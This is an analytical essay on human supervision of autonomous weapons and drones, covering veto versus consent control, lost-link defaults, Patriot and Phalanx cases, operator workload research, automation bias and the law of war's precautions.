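| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, and none of the group of about six was transmitting | No person was steering |
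| An unencrypted onboard computer held images of the terrain | The drone followed landmarks to the station |
| The code showed that the software could recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks | The software would choose its exact target, probably the tanks |

The first conclusion is fairly strong, but it is little evidence of who chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without antennas could be following a programmed route. The claim that software made the final selection therefore depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials say they examined. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that it makes the computers. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. Because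 the fatal drone hit a wall first, the point of impact cannot show what it was aiming at.

Later accounts differ on what, if anything, people chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that people chose the tanks, while OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the drone selected the station by itself. If Kramer's sources are right, people chose the station and the software chose something within it.

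The operators' choice of the station seems to have been the targeting decision that mattered for the three people who died, and the software's choice was closer to selecting an aim point. If an operator had picked out the propane tanks by hand and the drone had hit the same wall, the same three people would probably have died. If the operators had sent the drone to an ammunition dump outside the city, those three would have lived.

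This would be wrong if the software could search far beyond the station. A drone that found no tanks there and flew on to some beside a block of flats would have made a new decision about whom to endanger. How far this drone could search matters more for judging it than whether it contained an AI chip, but the distance is unclear.

Human control over the destination did not protect anybody either. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. If so, Russia chose the civilian target deliberately. A live picture would have let an operator see Bubynets running, but an operator who meant to blow up a petrol station might have continued anyway.

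### Fibre-optic control

A drone that trails an optical fibre lets the pilot keep making decisions after a radio-controlled drone would need a lock. Unlike a jammed radio link, the fibre can carry full video until impact. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so the cable itself adds almost no delay. The pilot can steer away from the cyclist, see that a different truck has come out of the trees, or reject a target that looks civilian up close. With the unmagnified camera assumed above, the pilot still has only two seconds to reject a target that looks civilian up close, and a drone that swerves at the last moment may explode nearby.

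The drone has to carry the whole length of its fibre, and every extra kilometre leaves less weight for the battery or the warhead. The fibre can also snag or break on trees and buildings, and the crew then loses the link anyway. Fibre would be impractical for a Hornet on a 160-kilometre flight, and a crew cannot easily fly dozens of drones on separate fibres through the same wood.

Controlling a drone through a fibre also occupies a pilot until impact, and the pilot is usually within the cable's length of the enemy. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. An army that wants to protect them therefore has a reason to prefer drones that need no pilot during the attack, even where a fibre would reach.

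## Supervision by veto

A supervisor with a veto lets the machine choose targets and steps in only to stop an attack. If the supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not if the machine needed the supervisor's consent for each attack.

Suppose a drone reports a truck while its supervisor is busy with another vehicle. If the drone needs consent to attack, the truck drives away, but if it attacks unless vetoed, it destroys the truck whether the cargo is weapons or food. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call these arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time to react.

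What happens when the link fails depends on the arrangement and the lost-link default:

| Arrangement | Link works, supervisor sends nothing | Link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | No attack | No attack |
| Veto, with a default to continue | Attack | Attack, and nobody can stop it |
| Veto, with a default to hold fire | Attack | No attack |

A broken link makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous unless the weapon holds fire by default. To hold fire only during an outage, the vehicle has to distinguish a broken link from a supervisor who hasn't sent a veto. It can regularly check that messages still get through, which takes very little data, but this doesn't show whether anyone is looking at the screen.

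The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a move away from consent. It describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but a person monitoring a system has a veto only if they can stop the action in time.

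### What a working veto needs

Five things have to go right before a supervisor can stop a mistaken attack:

1. The supervisor receives notice of the intended attack.
2. The notice contains enough evidence to judge the target.
3. There is time to judge it.
4. The supervisor pays attention and notices the error.
5. The stop order reaches the vehicle while it can still break off.

Suppose the notice arrives with a probability of 0.8, the supervisor attends to it with a probability of 0.9 and recognises the error with a probability of 0.7, and the stop order arrives in time with a probability of 0.8. The evidence and the time available are part of the 0.7. The chance of stopping a mistaken attack is then

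0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

Under veto, about 60 of every 100 mistaken attacks go ahead, even though no single figure looks alarming. Under consent, a mistaken attack goes ahead only if the notice arrives, the supervisor attends to it but misses the error, and the approval gets back in time. With the same figures, the probability of this is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 17 in 100.

Requiring consent prevents some correct attacks. If the supervisor approves every correct target they attend to, only about 58 of every 100 correct attacks take place, compared with all 100 under a veto that nobody misuses. Consent also loses its advantage if the supervisor approves whatever appears, because about 58 of every 100 mistaken attacks then go ahead too, nearly as many as under the veto. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation making a similar point, that an operator "only reflexively pressing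 a button" exercises little judgement.

Multiplying the four figures assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which they don't under jamming. The same jammer can block the notice, spoil the picture and block the stop order. Jamming also often happens during heavy fighting, when the supervisor is busiest. The next table keeps the same average for each step but splits the attacks equally between clear and jammed conditions.

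| Conditions | Notice arrives | Attended to | Error recognised | Stop order arrives | Mistaken attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Jammed | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 20% |

Overall, the veto now works in 46 percent of cases, slightly more often than simple multiplication would give, because the failures tend to occur in the same attacks. If nine in ten attacks happen under jamming, the veto works only about a quarter of the time, even though it would work nearly three quarters of the time in a test over a clear link.

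### What the vehicle does when the link fails

| Lost-link default | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | Targets that appear during the outage escape, and the vehicle uses up fuel | Low, though the vehicle may crash |
| Return | The rest of the mission is lost, and the enemy may follow the vehicle to its crew | Low, though the vehicle may crash on the way |
| Finish the approved target | New targets escape | People may approach the target after approval, or the tracker may jump to another object |
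| Continue within the approved set | Little, apart from weapons wasted on decoys and wrecks | Highest, because false alarms continue and nobody can stop an attack |

"Finish the approved target" is ambiguous under a veto. If a drone announces a truck and the link fails two seconds later, nobody has approved the truck, and the supervisor may not even have seen the notice. A vehicle that treats every announced target as approved would in effect be continuing within the set, although the name of the rule implies that a person approved each target.

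The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that no authorised person had already selected. The Department of Defense left this requirement out of the 2023 version. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets during an outage would not count as semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a link, it can only end the engagement. But if the commander intended the weapon to keep attacking through an outage, the loss of contact alone would not trigger this rule.

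The main objection to holding fire is that it lets an enemy disarm the vehicle with a jammer. Where jamming is routine, as it is near the front in Ukraine, a drone with this default might seldom attack a new target. The directive's glossary allows for this concern. It lists jamming among the causes of failure but adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

There are three replies. A jammer has to transmit, so its enemies can locate and attack it. Jamming does not necessarily save a target that a person approved before the link failed. And a default to continue gives the enemy a different opportunity, since it can choose when to cut off the supervisor, such as just as the drone reaches a row of decoys beside a clinic. None of these replies helps much when a cheap jammer on a truck protects the truck for the two minutes that matter.

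Commanders can reduce this disadvantage by changing the default to suit the surroundings. In the earlier example of five tanks among 200 civilian vehicles, the weapons made on average 4.75 correct attacks and two wrong ones. If the link were down for half of those attacks, holding fire would prevent one wrong attack but also about 2.4 correct ones. With only 20 civilian vehicles in the area, holding fire would still prevent about 2.4 correct attacks, but an average of only 0.1 wrong attacks. A commander might reasonably choose to hold fire in the first area but not in the second. This still requires somebody to know which kind of area the vehicle is in.

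### Phalanx

The Phalanx gun on US warships works in conditions that suit supervision by veto. Horowitz says the Navy has used it safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, though he gives no count of mistaken engagements.

Even here, the crew would rarely have time to veto a burst of fire. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun opens fire when it is 1.5 kilometres away, the crew has five seconds before impact. They control the gun mainly by switching its automatic mode on when they expect an attack and off when a friendly helicopter is due.

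Letting the gun fire by default is easier to justify because a missed threat could kill the people on board within seconds. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship, and the crew can shut the gun down by hand.

According to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), the older US directive required people to be at the same place as a supervised autonomous weapon unless senior officials approved an exception. The 2023 version lets the Pentagon put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel, to defend it against equipment such as missiles and aircraft, without that approval. Switching the weapon off then depends on a radio link. Because the vessel has no crew to protect, there is also less reason to let the weapon fire when nobody can reach it.

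### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews had more time than a Phalanx crew has, but they still failed to catch the system's errors. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They launched after the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the pilot and navigator.

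The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The system's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq's known weapons would have justified much narrower ones. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and lacked the wider information that might have let them identify the Tornado.

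The crew launched the missile themselves, so formally this was consent. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Both descriptions can be accurate if the software identified the target and the crew acted on that identification. A crew that fired on the computer's classification would probably not have vetoed an automatic launch based on it.

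On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports made both batteries and the centre "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

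If three posts judged independently and each had a 30 percent chance of missing an error, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But these posts watched similar equipment and heard each other's conclusions, so the extra people increased confidence while doing little to help catch errors.

The Army had earlier warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes a series of operational tests in which the system had misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Supervisors are unlikely to look for an error that their instructors believe the system doesn't make. Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing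 described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, and that none caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended more operator control, because the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

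### A loitering munition with an abort link

A loitering munition circling over a road might select a truck, notify its supervisor and begin a 20-second dive, which the supervisor can call off over an abort link. A 20-kilobyte snapshot takes about 3 seconds to send at dial-up speed, the supervisor needs 15 seconds to judge it, and the stop order takes another second. That leaves one second, provided that the supervisor was free when the notice came and the munition can still pull up. At 2.4 kilobits per second, the munition would hit the truck before the snapshot arrived.

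Designers could have the munition announce its target and circle for another minute before diving, which a ship's gun cannot do. But a munition that can wait a minute for a "no" can usually wait a minute for a "yes", and a "yes" takes no more data. A veto allows more attacks than requiring approval does because it also permits those in which the supervisor was busy, undecided or cut off. Some of those supervisors would have agreed, but treating them all as having agreed is hard to justify when waiting would only let a truck escape.

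As with a target lock, the link is likely to fail during the final approach. Even if the stop order arrives, the munition can break off its attack only if it has enough height and fuel, and somewhere safe to go.

Success against missiles at sea is therefore weak evidence for this weapon. A missile's speed and course help identify it, whereas a military truck moves much like a civilian one. The ship's gun fires at things that approach the ship, but the munition searches for targets along a road where people live. Horowitz himself finds it easier to imagine algorithms that accurately target ships or aircraft than ones that attack individual people, let alone ones that judge whether a person is a combatant. Patriot's record suggests that even in the air, automated targeting is safe only when few friendly or civilian aircraft are present.

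### Letting people back in

An outage may end while the vehicle still has fuel and weapons. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect states to field fully autonomous weapons and argue that these should have "reentry" pathways that let a commander override the weapon or at least turn it off. They cite a Russian officer during the Cold War who declined to report what proved to be a false warning of a missile attack, although the computer rated its data as highly reliable. A supervisor who regains contact with a drone may likewise know something that its sensors cannot detect.

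Jensen and Sharp expect people to defer to machines even more as the machines improve, so they want armed forces to encourage justified intervention. They would also hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make matters worse. These aims could conflict, because staying silent is safer for a supervisor who can be punished for wrongly stopping the machine but not for wrongly going along with it. Central Command found no negligence by the Tornado's attackers, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it disciplined nobody over either shootdown. Armed forces could also punish unreasonable silence, but investigators would struggle to prove that someone should have noticed an error within 15 seconds.

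A supervisor who returns after an outage also has to catch up. Cowen and Williams propose "graceful degradation", in which a system that is compensating for a problem warns people of this before it fails, and reduces its own automation. Their example is an unmanned boat that increases engine power to hold its speed when it meets a current or has seaweed around its propeller. The operator should learn how quickly conditions are changing, even while the boat is holding its speed. A vehicle could similarly warn its supervisor that its link was fading. While the link still worked, the supervisor could order the vehicle to hold fire. When contact returned, the vehicle could first send a short list of what it had attacked and what it was about to attack.

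Contact may return only briefly. If the link works for 15 seconds at dial-up speed, a 50-kilobyte image takes 7 seconds to arrive, and a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to judge it will answer after the link has closed. A stop order takes a fraction of a second to send, so the supervisor could stop the attack first and examine the image afterwards. If the image shows a rocket launcher but the link has failed again by then, the supervisor cannot cancel the stop order and the launcher gets away.

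## How many decisions one supervisor can handle

A slow link rules out flying a vehicle by hand, because the pilot would be steering by pictures several seconds old. Designers therefore automate the flying, which leaves the operator with long gaps between decisions. An army short of trained people will want each operator to use those gaps to supervise more vehicles. DARPA's CODE programme planned for one person to command six or more aircraft, and Ukraine has urgent reasons to do something similar. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, says that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength.

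Each extra vehicle may need little data, but it also takes some of the operator's attention. A weak link can make this worse by causing requests to arrive all at once. If six drones lose contact behind a ridge and regain it together, each may have a picture of a possible target to send. At 15 seconds per judgement, the last picture waits 75 seconds before the operator looks at it. If the targets stay in view for only 30 seconds, the operator can answer only one drone in time.

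### The fan-out formula

Engineers use "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one person can control effectively. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that other researchers proposed for ground robots:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If NT is 120 seconds and IT is 20 seconds, the formula gives 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 vehicles. After attending to one vehicle, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to attend to six others.

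Seven vehicles at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle, leaving no slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five vehicles would keep this operator busy 71 percent of the time and four would keep them busy 57 percent, so four is a safer number.

Vehicles also have to wait for the operator. Some of them wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, and others wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

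fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 40 seconds of waiting, the same operator can handle 120 / (20 + 40) + 1 = 3 vehicles.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. The waiting time itself depends on the number of vehicles, so researchers would have to measure it again for each team size. For example, a delay measured with seven vehicles would probably shrink if the operator had only three.

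### Why an approver has to be idle

The fan-out formula suits a vehicle that slowly drifts off course and can tolerate some delay. A drone that needs approval for each attack may need nothing for an hour and then an answer within seconds. Queueing theory gives a better idea of the limit here. If possible targets turn up at random and every judgement takes the same time, the average wait in the queue is

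wait = u × S / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of time the operator is busy and S is the number of seconds per judgement.

| Share of time busy | Average wait at 15 seconds per judgement |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 seconds |
| 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 70% | 17.5 seconds |
| 90% | 67.5 seconds |

In the earlier example of a slow link, sending the picture took 7 seconds, judging it took 15 seconds and replying took 1 second. If the target stays in view for 30 seconds, the request can wait in the queue for at most 7 seconds. The average wait stays below 7 seconds only if the operator is idle slightly more than half the time.

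If each drone reports one possible target every two minutes on average, the operator can supervise three drones on these terms. The same operator could handle reports from eight drones if delays didn't matter. Even with three, some pictures will wait much longer than the average. Although the operator sits idle for over half of a shift, adding more drones would use up the idle time that makes prompt answers possible.

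### The Tomahawk experiments

Cummings and Guerlain tested how many Tomahawk cruise missiles one person could redirect in flight. In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles on two screens and reassigned missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and were less aware of the situation. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which reviews such experiments, therefore lists the operators' capacity as 12.

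That number is easy to misread, because the operators were choosing missiles for targets, not deciding whether each target was lawful to attack. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe a controller who hears about a new target, works out which missiles have the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it, and chooses one. Somebody else has usually decided that the target is worth hitting. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike, which would take eleven controllers at twelve missiles each. Examining 128 targets from scratch would take many more people.

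Reading messages takes attention away from the vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite studies of military operations centres in which people did worse at their main task while following several streams of chat. But the same chat may include news that a target is no longer valid, so a weapons supervisor who ignores it to concentrate on the vehicles may miss the order to stop.

The review compares the largest number of vehicles that operators managed in several simulations:

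| Simulated vehicles | Who handled navigation | Who made decisions about the mission | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drone | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot | Computer, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Drones in two other studies | Computer, mostly with approval | Computer proposed, operator approved | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Computer, with approval | Computer offered one or more options | 5 |
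| Munitions searching a wide area | Computer | Computer proposed, operator approved or could veto | 8 |
| Tomahawks | Computer | Computer proposed, operator approved | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the jump to eight or more vehicles per operator with letting the computer act unless the operator objects. But in their own ratings, the Tomahawk operators still approved decisions about the mission, while navigation ran entirely without them. This suggests that an armed force can gain a good deal by automating the flying while keeping human approval for attacks. The evidence is rough, since the reviewers assigned the ratings after the studies were done, and most of the studies relied on an expert observer to judge whether the operator was coping.

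### Four levels of automation at MIT

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared levels of automation more directly. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked twelve people to supervise four simulated aircraft that had 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators dealt with changes to the plan. Nine of the twelve were serving officers or trainee officers. Each participant used one of four versions of the software:

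| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a timeline |
| Active | Also marked busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

When the plan changed often, people using the super-active version scored significantly higher than those using the active one. The active version did worst, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Its warnings about busy periods led operators to keep rearranging events far ahead in the timetable while they left aircraft that needed immediate help waiting.

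Cummings and Mitchell used data from this experiment to test their extended fan-out formula. When they included the waiting times, the predicted capacity fell by 36 percent with the super-active version and by up to 67 percent with the others. Cuts of that size would reduce the seven vehicles in the earlier example to four at best and two at worst.

Most of the waiting happened because operators did not notice that an aircraft needed them. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on the aircraft's problem and 35 seconds in a queue. A faster link would therefore have removed little of the delay. Software that draws attention to the vehicle that needs it might help more, though the active version shows that this can also draw attention away from something more urgent.

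The experiment also provides a rare count of attacks that should not have happened. During each session, headquarters withdrew some targets through a red chat message accompanied by a sound. Operators destroyed one withdrawn target in the sessions with few changes to the plan and seven in the sessions with many. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the easier session and three in the harder one, so the rate rose from about 4 percent to 19 percent. These errors occurred even though nobody had jammed the messages and the operators were supervising only four aircraft.

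The report's summary says that the veto mode had more of these errors, but its results section does not support this. Only three people used each version, the difference was far from statistically significant, and people firing manually also seemed prone to the error. The effect of workload is better supported, because every participant took part in both sessions. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, still report evidence that people in the veto mode relied too much on the computer. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same three people.

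These simulations are now dated, because many participants spent their time on routes, fuel and timetables, which software can increasingly manage alone. Current systems also search through video and suggest what to attack, which the MIT aircraft did not do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison shows how much faster staff can process targets, but not whether they judge them equally well.

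The old capacity figures could therefore be too low for supervising flight and too high for judging targets. Once software handles navigation, the person's remaining work is mostly judging targets, and a better autopilot does not shorten the time needed to work out whether a man beside a truck is a soldier.

### Approving a machine that is usually right

Requiring consent is meant to make operators check each proposal. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Ruff and others in which people supervised up to four drones. Operators who had to approve each proposal performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more than those who could only veto. Cummings and Mitchell report that a later study by the same group found no difference. Taken together with the MIT results, these studies don't clearly show that either method leads to better performance, but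 requiring consent still has an advantage when the link fails.

Requiring an operator's consent does not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a 2006 study by Dunlap, reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators stayed in the loop throughout, approving or rejecting plans proposed by armed drones. They got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation they attacked more things that were not targets.

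Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper sketch of a Tomahawk display on 64 engineering students. Some saw only the data about each missile, and others also saw the computer's recommended choices. The test revealed a potential for automation bias, so the designers kept automation of the choice to a minimum. Another good reason to do this was that the computer might recommend the best missile for the present target when it had no data about a more important target that an intelligence agency expected to appear in ten minutes.

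People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and that the crew rejected its output under stress. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would help in cases like that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted a machine that was wrong, but if Kahn and colleagues' account is right, it could do harm in cases like that of the Vincennes.

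### A 2025 test of West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested both kinds of error on 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The team included Horowitz, who defends autonomous weapons by analogy with existing missiles. Each cadet looked at ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

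In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds. The researchers adjusted for both but acknowledge that they cannot prove military education was the cause.

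The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is harder to interpret because it probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The total number of rounds is almost exactly what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted. If those rounds are included, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

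Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of what they had said about testing. Drone supervisors usually have to take such assurances on trust too.

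The experiment is recent, but its "AI" was a script that gave wrong advice about half the time over ten rounds, whereas a supervisor might work for months with software that is right 99 times in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. Supervisors of reliable systems would therefore probably make them more often than the cadets did. Training is not a complete answer either, because *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

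Better software can reduce the number of mistaken attacks while making the supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the supervisor accepts 8 percent of the wrong ones, 0.8 mistaken attacks go ahead on average. If only one of the 100 is wrong but the supervisor accepts half of such errors, the average falls to 0.5. The second case is safer, but mainly because of the software. If fog or a new kind of decoy then raises the software's errors back to 10 in 100, a supervisor who still accepts half of them will approve five mistaken attacks on average.

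### Target volume in Ukraine

The Cipher Brief's essay argues that similar pressures have already weakened human oversight in Ukraine. It reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people still check targets and decide which to attack. The essay asks when that check becomes a formality because exhausted staff approve recommendations they cannot properly review.

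The number of recommendations alone does not show how many one supervisor can handle. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds around the clock. Checking them all would take 50 hours a week at 15 seconds each, which two people could share, but 1,000 hours at five minutes each, which would take 25 people working 40 hours a week. The essay does not give the number of people who do the checking, how long they take or how many recommendations they reject. Many of the 12,000 may also be repeated sightings or things that nobody intends to attack.

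A weekly total also doesn't show how busy the worst hours are. If a tenth of the week's detections came during a two-hour assault, there would be one every six seconds. Checking each for 15 seconds would take two or three people working continuously, and checking each for five minutes would take 50. This would fit with the operators' reports of overload that Carey cites, though those reports also lack measurements.

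The essay adds that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in other conflicts, including Gaza. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports about Lavender, the software Israel used there to search for suspected combatants, were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They also say that Israel's use of the software reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, part of the problem was the commanders' rules, which giving operators more time would not have fixed.

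The experiments did not measure how often supervisors correctly refuse an unlawful attack. The MIT operators had to obey an order withdrawing a target, and the cadets had to recognise an aircraft. A supervisor can do both correctly and still approve an unlawful strike, for example on a correctly identified military truck parked among so many civilians that attacking it would be disproportionate. Nobody has published a count of how many unlawful attacks supervisors in Ukraine refused and how many they approved.

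Such cases would be difficult to study in the field, partly because they may be rare. If one recommendation in 200 were unlawful and a supervisor judged 200 in a shift, researchers would need about 100 shifts to observe 100 such cases, and lawyers would have to review all 20,000 recommendations to find them. Researchers could plant unlawful recommendations in a simulator, but they would have to do so rarely, because a supervisor who expects one in every ten will look more carefully than one who has seen nothing wrong for a week.

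## What the law of war and official policy require

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what an attacker may target and how much harm to civilians the attacker may accept. A supervisor may therefore have a legal duty not to attack a truck even after correctly identifying it as military. Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments disagree about what the rules require when nobody can communicate with the weapon, and about whether to add new ones.

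### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually stops qualifying once it has burnt out, and a warehouse qualifies only while the enemy uses it or intends to. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. A target's legal status may therefore change within hours of an officer approving it.

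Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol does not specify how much military advantage justifies a given amount of civilian harm. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the harm that actually results does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

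Article 57 sets out the precautions that an attacker has to take:

| Duty | Applied to a truck parked beside a market |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Find out whether the truck carries shells or vegetables |
| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible | Use a smaller warhead, or wait until the truck drives off |
| Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack | Leave the truck alone if too many shoppers would die |
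| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive | Call the drone off when a bus pulls up |
| Warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit | Usually impossible, because the truck would leave too |
| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Attack a similar truck on an empty road |

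The duties to verify the target and to refrain from a disproportionate attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including both the commander who approves a set of targets and the operator who launches the drone. The law doesn't assign the duty to cancel an attack to anyone in particular, which is a problem when no one is monitoring the attack.

The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. No treaty specifies how much doubt triggers this rule, so an engineer who sets a drone to attack at 90 percent confidence is choosing that threshold themselves.

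### What "feasible" means and whom the Protocol binds

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Several other states made similar declarations. A check can therefore be possible but not feasible. For example, the crew should probably send a second drone with a better camera to look at the truck first if that drone is free, but they may not have to if it is guiding a platoon out of an ambush.

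A weak link makes some checks impracticable, but commanders' decisions also affect what is practicable. A headquarters that assigns thirty drones to one operator has made careful review impossible, and it would be odd to treat the resulting overload as an excuse for the operator's mistakes. It would be equally odd to accept a weak link as an excuse from a crew that could have put up a relay aircraft but did not.

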